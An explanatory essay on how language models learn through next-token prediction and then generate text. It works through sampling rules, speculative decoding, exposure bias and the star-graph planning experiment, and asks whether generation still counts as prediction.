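# Prediction in training and generation in use: what language models do, and what it says about prediction in human cognition

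## How does a language model learn to predict text, and how does it then write it?

A language model is a computer program that, given the start of a text, computes how likely each possible next piece is. The chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which their developers train in stages. In the first and largest stage, pretraining, the model predicts each next piece of a huge body of existing text. An algorithm compares each prediction with the piece that follows and adjusts the model's weights, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output. Engineers call the resulting model a base model. Post-training then uses example answers and rewards for good responses to turn the base model into an assistant.

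During pretraining, the text already exists, so the model's prediction can always be checked against the correct next piece. When the model answers a user's question, nobody has written the answer yet, so there is no correct next piece to check the model's output against. Engineers call both activities "next-token prediction". In *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) complain that people often conflate the two phases, and they argue for treating them separately.

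The difference between training and generation also matters for predictive processing, a family of theories on which the brain works by predicting its sensory input and reducing prediction error, the mismatch between what it predicted and what happened. On these theories, this process produces perception and learning, and in some versions movement too. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a 2026 blog essay, calls the brain's way of learning a "very close (not exact) analogue" of next-token training. If the analogy is right, does it still hold once a model stops receiving corrections and starts to write, and is the model's fluency without them evidence against the theory? The answer depends first on what a model computes in each phase.

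### From text to probabilities

Before a model can process a text, software cuts it into tokens. A token is a word, a piece of a word, or a punctuation mark. Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, including common words such as "the" and fragments such as "re" and "pre". In the example that follows, every word counts as one token.

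Given the words "The cat sat on the", the model's network condenses them into a long list of numbers, from which it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. The scores can be any numbers, positive or negative, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. Suppose only three tokens were possible, with scores of 0.92 for "mat", 0.41 for "floor" and 0 for "chair". The exponentials are about 2.5, 1.5 and 1, which add up to about 5, so the probabilities are about 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The probabilities a model gives to every possible next token, given the text so far, are called the next-token distribution. A real model gives some probability to every token in its vocabulary, since softmax never returns exactly zero. Engineers call the whole computation, from input tokens to probabilities, a forward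 pass.

### Training on existing text

Suppose the training text contains the sentence "The cat sat on the floor". Its six tokens yield five predictions: "cat" after "The", "sat" after "The cat", and so on up to "floor" after "The cat sat on the". Boris the Brave's *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term* (2026), another blog essay, splits nearly the same sentence in the same way. In practice, as Sebastian Raschka explains in a tutorial, the software lines up the text with a copy shifted by one position, so that each token is paired with the next. The correct answers are already in the text, so no human has to label anything.

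The score for each prediction is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true token. The model gave "floor" 0.3, so the loss is −ln 0.3 ≈ 1.20. If the sentence had ended in "mat", the loss would have been −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69, and a true token with a probability of only 0.01 would have given a loss of 4.61. The loss depends only on the probability of the true token, so dividing the remaining 0.7 differently between "mat" and "chair" would not have changed it.

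The software then works out how the loss would change if each score moved a little. A formula in Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, makes this easy to derive: the logarithm of a token's probability equals its score minus the logarithm of the sum of all the exponentiated scores. Writing z for a score, the loss on "floor" is therefore

−z(floor) + ln(e^z(mat) + e^z(floor) + e^z(chair)).

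The derivative of the loss with respect to any token's score is that token's probability, minus 1 if the token is the true one. For "mat", "floor" and "chair", this gives a gradient of (0.5, −0.7, 0.2). Training moves the scores in the opposite direction, so the score of "floor" goes up and the other two go down, "mat" by more than "chair" because "mat" had the higher probability. If one could shift the scores directly by a tenth of the gradient in this opposite direction, the probability of "floor" would rise from 0.30 to about 0.32 and the loss would fall from 1.20 to about 1.13.

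Training can change the scores only by changing the weights that produce them. An algorithm called backpropagation applies the chain rule of calculus backwards through the network to find how the loss depends on each weight. OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 had 175 billion weights. The software averages these results over a small random batch of text, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and goes on to the next batch. Unlike a table of which words followed which, the model uses the same weights for every context, so a correction made on one sentence also shifts its predictions in similar sentences, including ones that appear nowhere in the training text.

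A model can be corrected even when its prediction was good. If "mat" follows these five words half the time in the training text, "floor" three times in ten and "chair" twice in ten, the model's distribution is exactly right, but every occurrence still produces a loss and a gradient. The gradients cancel only on average: (−0.5, 0.3, 0.2) for half of the cases, (0.5, −0.7, 0.2) for three tenths and (0.5, 0.3, −0.8) for the rest have a weighted sum of zero. The average loss stays at about 1.03, and no model that sees only these five words can get below that. Cross-entropy thus pulls the model towards the frequencies in the text, and a model that put everything on "mat" would have a much higher average loss. Aboulalaâ notes that the logarithmic loss is, up to rescaling, the only scoring rule that rewards accurate probabilities while looking solely at the probability of what happened. He also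 points out that no term in the rule refers to the world, so a high probability marks a continuation as typical of the training text, whether or not it is true.

During training, the model predicts each word from the true text before it, rather than from its own earlier predictions. This is called teacher forcing. In the example, the model favoured "mat", but the text continues with "floor", so the model next predicts what comes after "The cat sat on the floor".

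Teacher forcing also makes training fast. All the tokens of a passage are available from the start, so the model can process every position in a single forward pass, while a mask prevents each position from using the tokens after it. A passage of a few thousand tokens gives a few thousand scored predictions at once. Krishnamurthy puts training texts at between 1 and 20 trillion tokens in total, and training on that much text would probably be impractical without this speed.

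### Writing new text

After training, the weights normally stay fixed. When a user types "The cat sat on the", the model runs the same forward pass as in training and produces the same distribution: 0.5 for "mat", 0.3 for "floor" and 0.2 for "chair". This time there is no shifted copy of the text to compare it with. Instead, the software picks one token from the distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. If it picks "floor", the next pass starts from "The cat sat on the floor" and gives probabilities for the next token, such as a full stop or "and". The loop continues until the software picks a special end-of-text token, the text reaches a maximum length, or a rule in the surrounding application stops it.

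Training and generation differ little, as can be seen in nanoGPT, a compact program that the researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote to reproduce OpenAI's GPT-2. Both use the same function in *nanogpt / model.py*, which computes the loss over all positions if the calling program supplies target tokens and otherwise returns only scores. The commands that compute the gradient and change the weights are in a separate training script, which the generation loop does not use.

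Writing is a slower business than training, token for token. Sebastian Raschka gives the reason: the software cannot choose a token before the previous one exists, so a long answer takes many forward passes, one after another. It can store the intermediate results for earlier tokens and reuse them, which saves a great deal of computation but does not remove the wait. (Some models, called diffusion models, do not produce their tokens in sequence. They are less common in chatbots, and the account here does not apply to them.)

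At each step of generation, a language model computes a probability for every token, as it did in training. A separate rule outside the network then chooses which token to write, and pretraining itself does not determine what that rule should be. Krishnamurthy describes generation as the model repeatedly answering the question it learned to answer in training, which is accurate for the forward pass but leaves out this choice. Aboulalaâ warns against the phrase "predict the next best word" because it leaves out the same step.

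### Choosing a token

The most direct rule is sampling, which means choosing the next token at random according to the next-token distribution. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, they divide a line of length 1 into stretches of those lengths. The software generates a random number between 0 and 1 and chooses the token whose stretch contains it. The number 0.62, for example, falls in the second stretch, which belongs to "floor". Over many runs, "floor" would turn up about three times in ten. What the model has learned affects the choice only through the lengths of the stretches.

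Greedy choice always takes the most probable token instead of using a random number. In the example, it writes "mat" on every run and never "floor" or "chair", although the model gives those two a combined probability of 0.5. Greedy choice can also miss the most probable text. Suppose the most probable token after "mat" has a probability of 0.4, and the most probable token after "floor" has a probability of 0.9. The best two-token continuation starting with "mat" then has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, and the best one starting with "floor" has a probability of 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, but greedy choice has already picked "mat". Beam search reduces this problem by keeping several partial texts at once and dropping the less probable ones as it proceeds.

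Temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the most probable options. Before applying softmax, the software divides all the scores by a number T, which has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. At T = 0.5, the probabilities in the example are squared, to 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, then rescaled to about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, so the most probable option gains at the expense of the others. At T = 2, the probabilities move closer together, to about 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26. A temperature of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged, which gives plain sampling, and as T approaches zero the rule becomes greedy choice.

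Temperature changes how often unlikely tokens appear but never excludes them. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p sampling, excludes the least likely ones. The software ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold p, rescales these and samples from them. With p at 0.75, "mat" and "floor" are kept because they add up to 0.8, and "chair" is dropped. Rescaling then gives "mat" a probability of 0.625 and "floor" 0.375. Typical thresholds are higher, between 0.9 and 0.95. The size of the group varies with the context, so it may contain a single token after "The capital of France is" and hundreds after "The story begins with". An older rule, top-k sampling, keeps the same number of tokens in every context, so it tends to keep too many in the first case and too few in the second.

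Holtzman, Buys and colleagues introduced nucleus sampling and made the case for it in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019). They had GPT-2, then among the strongest public models, write 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens by various rules, each starting from the opening of a real web page, and compared the results with human text. Beam search produced text that was far more probable under the model than human text, but much worse. Given a news item about unicorns in the Andes, it repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. Sampling from the full distribution produced text that was less probable than human text and close to gibberish. Nucleus sampling produced text whose probability was closest to that of human text.

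Holtzman and colleagues concluded that full sampling goes wrong because of the tens of thousands of tokens at the bottom of the distribution. Each has a tiny probability, but GPT-2 gave them too much probability in total. Aboulalaâ made a rough calculation that if implausible tokens have a combined probability of 3 per cent at each step, a text of 500 tokens will almost certainly contain at least one. In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) later proved that the remedy, discarding all tokens below a probability threshold, can guarantee that every token selected could really occur at that point. The guarantee is weak, since a token that could occur may still be a poor choice, but it explains why such a crude method works at all.

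A language model is trained to give real text a high probability, but it does not write well when the software uses beam search to look for the most probable text. Human writing regularly includes moderately unlikely words, and text made only of the most likely ones is dull or repeats itself.

Developers used to let customers choose these settings, but with some recent models they no longer do. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* warns that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 ignores any values for temperature, top-p and top-k. The documentation of LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to many companies' models, notes that Claude Fable 5.1 rejects requests with a non-default temperature or top-p. These systems must still use some rule to turn distributions into tokens, but users can't choose it.

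### The predictions nobody looks at

Before a model can write anything, it has to process the prompt, a step engineers call prefill. It then writes token by token, which they call decoding. Hugging Face's *Deep dive into Text Generation Inference with LLMs* describes both steps. Prefill looks much more like training than decoding does, because the complete text is available and the model processes all its positions together, as under teacher forcing. At each position, including those in the middle of the user's sentences, the model computes what it needs for a next-token distribution.

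Suppose a user types "The cat sat on the floor. Why?" After the fifth word, the model can again give "mat" a probability of 0.5, "floor" 0.3 and "chair" 0.2. Here there is a true next token, "floor", because the user has typed it. The loss would be 1.20, as in training, and the software could calculate it with almost no extra computation.

Generation software normally doesn't use the model's predictions at earlier positions in the prompt, because it needs only the distribution after the last token to start writing. Sebastian Raschka points out that a GPT model also returns scores for the earlier positions, which the generation loop then drops. Some systems don't compute those scores at all. When there are no targets, the code of *nanogpt / model.py* converts only the last position's internal numbers into scores. In both cases, the model uses the rest of its work on the earlier positions when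 it processes later tokens.

Users can often get these predictions. NVIDIA's *Additional Outputs*, a documentation page for the company's software for running models, lists a setting, off by default, that returns the scores for the prompt, and suggests using it to measure how likely the prompt was. Turning it on doesn't change the model's weights. Even in training, according to Sebastian Raschka, developers may leave the prompt out of the loss when they post-train a model on example conversations, so that only the assistant's answers count.

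The model therefore receives no corrections in use, for two reasons. When it writes, there is no true next token to compare its prediction with. The text it reads does supply the true next token, but the software doesn't use it to correct the model.

| | Pretraining | Reading a prompt | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | From the text so far to a next-token distribution | The same, though the software may skip the last step for all but the final position | The same |
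| Source of the text | Existing documents | The user or an application | The prompt, then the model's own earlier tokens |
| Target | The token that comes next in the document | The token that comes next in the prompt, which normally goes unused | None |
| Loss | Cross-entropy at every position | Possible to compute, but normally nobody does | None |
| Weight change | After every batch | None | None |

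## When a model writes, is it still predicting anything?

Engineers say that a language model predicts the next token during training, when it reads a prompt and when it writes. "Predict" can mean at least three things, and a weather forecaster does all of them. On Monday, the forecaster gives a 30 per cent probability of rain on Tuesday. This is an estimate of something with a true answer, because on Tuesday it will either rain or stay dry. On Tuesday evening, the forecaster compares the forecast with the weather and corrects the method that produced it.

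A base model also does all three in pretraining. When it reads a prompt, it does only the first two, because nothing corrects it. When it writes, it certainly does the first but not the third.

Authors rarely say which meaning of "prediction" they intend. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical account of these systems, defines next-token prediction as assigning a probability to every possible token given the ones before it. By that definition, a model predicts when it writes. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes writing as repeatedly predicting the most likely next token, which sounds more like guessing an answer. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, objects that nothing surprises a language model in use. His objection counts against prediction only if predicting includes checking against the outcome. It is harder to settle whether a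 writing model estimates anything that has a true answer, and this depends partly on what sampling does.

### From single tokens to whole texts

The chain rule of probability (a different rule from the chain rule of calculus, which backpropagation uses) gives the probability of a whole text as a product. Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁).

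A language model outputs these factors. If it gives "floor" a probability of 0.3 and a full stop after "floor" a probability of 0.9, the continuation "floor." has a probability of 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. If the software samples, it picks "floor" in 30 per cent of runs and adds the full stop in 90 per cent of those, so it writes "floor." in 27 per cent of all runs. The same reasoning applies to continuations of any length, so sampling one token at a time draws a whole text from the distribution over whole texts that training fitted. Aboulalaâ points out that this is exact as long as the random numbers at different steps are independent and the software does not change the probabilities. A temperature other than 1, or nucleus sampling, alters the distribution from which the text is drawn.

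The total training loss on a text determines how often the model would write that text from the same starting point. On the two tokens of "floor.", the loss would be −ln 0.3 − ln 0.9 ≈ 1.31, and e^−1.31 is again 0.27. Any training step that lowers the loss on a text therefore makes the model more likely to write it. This is why a model trained only to predict existing documents can also write new ones.

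Such a distribution is too large to store as a list, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 possible texts of a hundred tokens. The model can still compute the probability of any one of them from a hundred next-token distributions.

### A sample is a poor guess

Suppose someone writes a sentence that begins "The cat sat on the" and covers up the last word. A model gives "mat" a probability of 0.5, "floor" 0.3 and "chair" 0.2, and these probabilities match how often people write each word. Always guessing "mat" would be right 50 per cent of the time. Sampling a guess from the model's probabilities would be right only 38 per cent of the time, because it would correctly choose "mat" in 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of cases, "floor" in 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and "chair" in 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Sampling can never be right more often than guessing the most likely word, because its success rate is a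 weighted average of the probabilities, which cannot exceed the largest of them.

Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, distinguish distribution estimation, which means matching the frequencies in the data, from response prediction, which means returning a single output that is right as often as possible. In their example of a coin that lands heads more often than tails, a system predicting the next toss should say "heads" every time, while one reproducing the coin's behaviour must sometimes say "tails". Pretraining fits a model to a distribution, which plain sampling then reproduces.

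The two tasks differ even more over a long sequence. If a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time is tossed a hundred times, the best guess is a hundred heads, which will be right for about 90 tosses. A sampled sequence has about 90 heads and 10 tails in random places, and it will match the real tosses only about 82 times. But a real run of a hundred heads happens about once in 38,000 attempts, so the sampled sequence looks much more like a record of real tosses. Similarly, always taking the most probable token is better for guessing what a person wrote next, while sampling is better for producing text that a person could have written.

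People don't always guess in the best way either. Wagner and Abend mention psychological research in which people add randomness to their choices even when asked for a prediction. So a system whose output is partly random may still be trying to predict, although the randomness shows that the usual way of running a language model is badly suited to guessing.

### Predictor or simulator?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of research on AI alignment, argued in 2023 that GPT models are predictors, and neither imitators nor simulators. He disputed the belief that a model trained on human text can never become more capable than the people who wrote it, because predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. For example, the internet probably contains a list of numbers, each followed by the two primes that multiply to give it. The person who made the list could pick 101 and 103, multiply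 them and write down 10,403 first. A model that has read "10,403" has to factor it to predict what follows, and nobody knows a practical way to do that for primes hundreds of digits long. Similarly, people make mistakes without trying, but an observer would need to know a person very well to predict which ones they will make.

The argument is sound for training, where the factors are already on the page. It also applies to writing, because a model that continues the list with new entries has to write each product before its factors. The software picks the product's digits partly at random, so the model then has to factor whatever number results. If it can't, the list will contain false entries. The human author avoided this problem by starting with the factors.

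Critics replied that how hard a task is to do perfectly reveals little about a system that does it imperfectly. One imagined a game of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, yet a player who chooses at random still wins a third of the games. Real models are far from perfect prediction, so Yudkowsky's argument removes a supposed ceiling on what training could produce but doesn't show how close any given model comes to that potential.

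In 2022, the pseudonymous writer janus proposed that a GPT model is best described as a simulator. On this view, prediction is the training objective, and simulation happens when software samples from the model's predictions and feeds the results back in. janus compared the model to the laws of physics and the characters in its texts to the things that obey those laws. A model can generate a story about two characters with opposite goals without sharing either goal, just as the laws of physics apply equally to a fox and a rabbit.

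janus also used this picture against the idea that a model trained to predict would steer towards text that is easy to predict. In pretraining, its outputs never influence what it reads next, so training gives it no reason to do so. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) makes the same observation about pretraining: the model learns a distribution that it has no way of affecting.

Yudkowsky was describing the task the network is trained on, and janus was describing the network together with the loop that samples from it. Both descriptions can be true of the same system. The chain rule supports janus in one respect, since statisticians call this kind of step-by-step drawing from a random process "simulation". In everyday use, though, a simulation has to be of something, which the statistical meaning doesn't require.

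*Heads or Tails* (2025) tries to make the everyday meaning of simulation precise. It defines simulation as a relation between a simulator, a referent (the thing simulated) and an observer. The simulator simulates the referent if the observer's model of the referent is a simplified causal description of what goes on in the simulator. The paper's example is a language model simulating a coin toss, which can succeed or fail. By a standard like this, a model can write convincing text about a random process without simulating it. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) tested GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat on ten prompts, such as a request to roll a six-sided die. Both models always gave a possible result, but their token probabilities consistently differed from the true odds. Both are assistants, so the result may not hold for base models, but it shows that a model may or may not succeed as a simulator.

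### Does the writing have a true answer?

One objection is that a prediction needs a fact it can be right or wrong about, and that without one, "predict" is a metaphor engineers have carried over from training. Calling a model a simulator doesn't answer this objection.

A language model writing text is like a weather model started from an invented state, such as an unusually warm Atlantic with a storm west of Portugal. Meteorologists can also start a weather model from the recorded atmosphere of a day in 1990 and compare the output with what happened next. The program solves the same equations in both cases, and each step starts from the result of the step before. But the output from the invented state isn't a forecast, and nobody would call it wrong if no storm reached Lisbon. Pretraining is like the run from 1990, except that the archive supplies the true weather at every step.

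The comparison only partly supports the objection. The run with the invented storm can still be wrong, because the laws of physics determine how such a storm would develop, whether or not one ever forms. Its output is an estimate of what would happen. A writing model's output can be a similar estimate if there is a fact about how people would continue the text.

When a model continues a short and common opening, there is a correct probability for what comes next. Aboulalaâ defines the distribution that training aims at as the relative frequency of each passage among all passages of its length in the language. If half of all sentences that begin "The cat sat on the" continue with "mat", then the correct probability of "mat" is 0.5, even when only the model is writing the sentence. For a long and unusual prompt, no other text begins in the same way, so there is no frequency to count. A language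 model halfway through a novel of its own therefore has a much looser standard to meet than a weather model. One can still ask what a person would write next, but the answer depends on who the person is and what they want to say. *When Is Next-Token Prediction Useful?* (2026) makes the more general point that real text depends on facts, intentions and goals outside the words, and that the training data shows only the continuation someone wrote, not the full range of alternatives.

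A sampling model is always well calibrated about its own text, but only because the software uses the model's probabilities to choose the words. If the model gives "floor" a probability of 0.3, "floor" will turn up in about 30 per cent of runs. A network with random weights would be just as well calibrated about the gibberish it produced.

So the objection applies to the text the model is writing, which has no correct next token, but not to the model's weights, which training fitted to human writing and which can represent it inaccurately. When a base model writes, it applies an estimate of how people continue texts. As the text moves away from anything people have written, there is less and less to check that estimate against.

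### What the probabilities represent

Philosophers and computer scientists also disagree about what a probability of 0.7 in a model's output means. Aboulalaâ takes it to be an estimate of how often a token occurs and denies that it is a degree of belief. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70 per cent of the days when they forecast a 70 per cent chance of rain. A base model can be well calibrated in this way about which token comes next but not about what is true.

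Stengel-Eskin, Bansal and colleagues (2024) take the opposite view. They ask whether norms of rationality, including norms about how strongly to believe something, apply to language models, and propose reading a model's strength of belief directly from its next-token probabilities. If they are right, a model's probabilities can be coherent or incoherent in the way a person's beliefs can.

Wagner and Abend argue that the answer depends on what kind of response the prompt calls for. They compare the prompt "The keys to the cabinet" with a prompt that quotes the same words in a question about which word is most likely to follow them. After the fragment alone, the probability of "are" should match how often people continue that way. After the question, it should be close to 1 if "are" is the most common continuation, because a good answer always gives the most common one. They criticise earlier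 researchers who expected the same probabilities in both cases and blamed the model when they differed.

How often something appears in text is an unreliable guide to whether it is true. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention that a banana is yellow. Reading a model's probabilities as beliefs about the world requires assuming that people write things in proportion to how likely they are to be true, and the bananas are a counterexample. For a base model that continues ordinary text, there is a better case for reading the probabilities as estimates of how often words occur in a given context, since the training loss rewards matching those frequencies. That reading also becomes doubtful for assistants, because reward training adjusts the probabilities to favor responses that score well.

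Wagner and Abend recommend asking the model to state a probability in words. If it writes that a coin has a 60 per cent chance of landing heads, the statement is about the coin and can be true or false. Likewise, if a model writes "It will rain in Lisbon tomorrow", the sentence is about the weather and is a prediction in the ordinary sense, however the model chose its tokens. Wagner and Abend concede that the probabilities models state are often poorly calibrated, but cite evidence that they do better than token probabilities.

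### A guess that software checks

Some systems check predictions while they write. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model then computes its own probabilities for all of them in one forward pass. It can do this because the drafted tokens already exist, like the tokens of a prompt. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) introduced the method to make large models write faster without changing the distribution of their output.

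The software checks the draft from left to right and keeps each token to which the large model assigns at least as much probability as the small model did. If the large model assigns a token less, the software keeps it with a probability equal to the large model's probability divided by the small model's. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement for the rejected token from those to which the large model assigned more probability than the small one, with each token's chance proportional to the difference.

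Suppose the large model gives the usual probabilities after "The cat sat on the", and the small model is too fond of "mat":

| | mat | floor | chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model's probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Small model's probability | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Drafted and kept | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Chosen as a replacement | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total chance of appearing | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The software always keeps "floor" and "chair", and keeps "mat" five times in seven, which lowers its share from 0.7 to 0.5. In the other 20 per cent of cases, it rejects the draft and substitutes "floor" or "chair" equally often. The resulting probabilities are exactly the large model's. This works for any pair of models, because the share of each word that is kept equals the smaller of its two probabilities, and the replacements make up the difference wherever the large model's probability is higher.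 A bad small model therefore slows generation but doesn't alter the distribution of the text.

If the whole draft is kept, the software adds one more token from the large model. With a draft of five tokens and an 80 per cent chance of keeping each, each pass of the large model yields about 3.7 tokens on average. Leviathan and colleagues tested the method on T5-XXL, a Google model with 11 billion weights, using a version with 77 million weights to write the drafts. Translation from English to German became 2.6 times as fast with sampling and 3.4 times as fast with greedy choice. Even a table of which word tends to follow which produced drafts that were kept about 20 per cent of the time.

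With greedy choice, the small model's draft is literally a prediction, because the large model's most probable token is fixed and the draft either matches it or doesn't. In the translation test, it matched about 75 per cent of the time. With sampling, the check is looser. The software makes sure that each token appears as often as the large model's probabilities require, rather than comparing the draft with a token that the large model has already chosen. If the two models had identical distributions, the software would keep every draft, although two independent samples from the distribution in the example would agree only 38 per cent of the time.

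The check doesn't change the large model's output distribution, so it doesn't turn the large model's writing into a prediction. The small model didn't learn from its errors in these experiments either. A rejection changes the text but not the small model's weights, so in the same context it will give "mat" the same probability next time.

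## What changes when a model continues its own text?

When a language model writes, every token the software picks becomes part of what the model reads next. Suppose a model is writing a cake recipe and the software picks "salt" after "three cups of". The model must then continue a recipe with three cups of salt, and its training text contained very few of those. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, because training exposes the model only to true text, not to its own. *SOAR* (2026) traces the idea to a 2015 paper by Samy Bengio and colleagues, who proposed a partial remedy called scheduled sampling, which occasionally replaces a true token in the training text with one the model predicted.

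A perfect model would have no exposure bias. Its samples would have the same distribution as human text, by the chain rule, so its own output would never contain an unfamiliar kind of context. *DistillLens* (2026) describes a way to measure exposure bias in an imperfect model. Researchers let the model generate text and add up how far its next-token distributions are from those of a better model. They then subtract the total they would expect if the model's own text caused no extra error, and the difference measures the exposure bias.

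### Do small errors add up?

The computer scientist Yann LeCun argued on a 2023 slide entitled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" that errors must accumulate in autoregressive models, which continue their own output token by token. If each token has a probability e of being wrong, the probability that n tokens are all right is (1 − e)^n. With an error rate of 1 per cent, the probability that a text is free of errors is 0.99^200 ≈ 0.13 at 200 tokens and about 1 in 23,000 at 1,000 tokens.

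Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, state that the calculation assumes the error rate stays the same whatever the model has already written, and that the model can never repair an error. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) rules out repairs mathematically, by measuring distance from the correct answer so that later tokens can never reduce it. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects to the assumption of independence, because a language model uses its earlier output at every step.

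The formula also needs a clear definition of an error. Bachmann and Nagarajan's version assumes exactly one correct answer. That suits long multiplication, and *Faith and Fate* (2023) proved that, for idealised computations with many steps, the chance of a correct result falls exponentially as the problem grows. The assumption suits an email much less well, because thousands of different emails would be acceptable.

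"Doomed" is too strong, even if all the assumptions hold. Sinha and colleagues use the same formula to calculate how many steps a model can take before its chance of a perfect run falls to a half. The number is ln 0.5 / ln p, where p is the accuracy per step. It is about 69 steps at 99 per cent accuracy and 693 at 99.9 per cent, so cutting the error rate to a tenth allows about ten times as many steps.

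*Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) found that language models lost some quality when they continued their own text instead of human text, but the loss was small and did not grow with the length of the text they were continuing. The models seemed able to recover from their errors instead of accumulating them. This result may not hold for other kinds of token. *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens* (2025) reports a considerable loss for a model that generates sound, especially when it predicts several tokens at once for each moment.

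### The star-graph experiment

Bachmann and Nagarajan have a different objection to the compounding argument, which depends on the assumption that the model has learned to predict well and goes wrong only while writing. If so, a separate program could check the output, go back to the error and try again. They asked whether teacher forcing could keep a model from learning to predict well in the first place, a problem that no checking program could fix.

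Their test is a path-finding puzzle on a star-shaped graph. Several separate paths lead out from a start node, and the goal is the last node of one of them. A small example has the paths S → A → B → C and S → D → E → F. The prompt lists the six connections in random order and then names the start, S, and the goal, F. The correct answer is "S D E F". It is easy to find by working backwards from F, because only one connection leads to each node.

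Under teacher forcing, the model is given the true answer so far. To predict E after "S D", it only has to look up the connection that starts at D and can ignore the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to involuntary cues from its trainer. The shortcut works for every node except the first one after S, because several connections start at S. Once the model has found the shortcut, the later nodes produce almost no loss, so it learns nothing from them about working backwards. It would have to learn the whole backward search from the first node alone, where a search with one wrong step scores no better than a search with every step wrong.

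Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three networks on 200,000 such puzzles: a small transformer (the usual design for language models), the larger GPT-2, and Mamba, which has a different architecture. On new graphs of the same shape, all three did about as well as someone choosing a path at random. These are GPT-2's results, as percentages of puzzles solved:

| Paths from the start | Random choice | Ordinary training | Answer written backwards | Teacherless training |
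|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 5 | 20 | 19.4 | 99.6 | 99.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 10.3 | 99.8 | 97.8 |
| 20 | 5 | 3.5 | 99.9 | 0.0 |

When the researchers supplied a random first node, the models almost always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal, except on the graphs with 20 paths. When they supplied the correct first node, the small transformer rarely made a mistake, even on paths of 40 nodes. So the model went wrong at the first step, before it had generated any text, rather than by accumulating errors along the path.

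Writing the answer backwards, from goal to start, removes the difficulty, because each node then follows from the one before. Teacherless training keeps the normal order but replaces the true answer in the input with meaningless dummy tokens, so the model can't use the shortcut. This method worked for GPT-2 on several graphs but failed on others, and it mostly failed for the two networks without pretraining.

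In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a more reliable fix. They repeated the experiment with two paths, and ordinary training again stayed at 50 per cent however much data they used. Training the model to predict one extra token ahead raised accuracy to 100 per cent, although the model still generated one token at a time. On a graph that branches at every node, where the shortcut is useless, ordinary training began to work. Predicting several tokens still worked better in most settings, so the shortcut can't be the whole explanation. They also showed mathematically that, in a simplified network, the extra prediction leads the model to start from the goal and trace the path back.

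*The Belief State Transformer* (2024) also solves the puzzle, by training the model to predict the previous token from the text that follows it as well as the next token. But *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) found that, in tests on stories, several of these methods made models worse at predicting the next token.

The experiment shows that next-token training can fail to produce good next-token prediction, even with plenty of data and a network able to represent the solution. No one knows how often this happens outside puzzles. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the problem also affects stories whose twists the author must plan in advance, but they didn't test this, and they say it is unclear whether it affects ordinary text. A model that can write out its working can easily avoid the problem by listing the path backwards before it answers.

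### Why the most probable text repeats itself

Holtzman and colleagues used perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token, to compare GPT-2's repetitive text with human writing. A perplexity of 12 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. Under GPT-2, human text had a perplexity of 12.4, while GPT-2's own text had a perplexity of 1.5 with greedy choice and 22.7 with plain sampling. With greedy choice, 74 per cent of the passages ended in a loop, repeating the same phrase at least three times, compared with 0.3 per cent of the human passages.

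Holtzman and colleagues suggest that human writing is less predictable than a model's most probable text because people avoid stating the obvious. The most probable text is therefore atypical, just as a hundred heads in a row is atypical of a coin biased towards heads, even though it is the most probable sequence. When they widened the beam search to 64 or more partial texts, GPT-2 produced empty text. Each further token multiplies a text's probability by a number below one, so very short texts have an advantage.

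In these loops, each repetition also raised the probability of another, for nearly every phrase the researchers tried, even random ones. GPT-2 may have been roughly right to predict this, since a document that has already repeated a phrase five times is probably a song, a form or spam, and will probably repeat it again. But here no author had chosen to write such a document. The software had picked the repeated phrase, and the model used it as evidence of what kind of text it was continuing.

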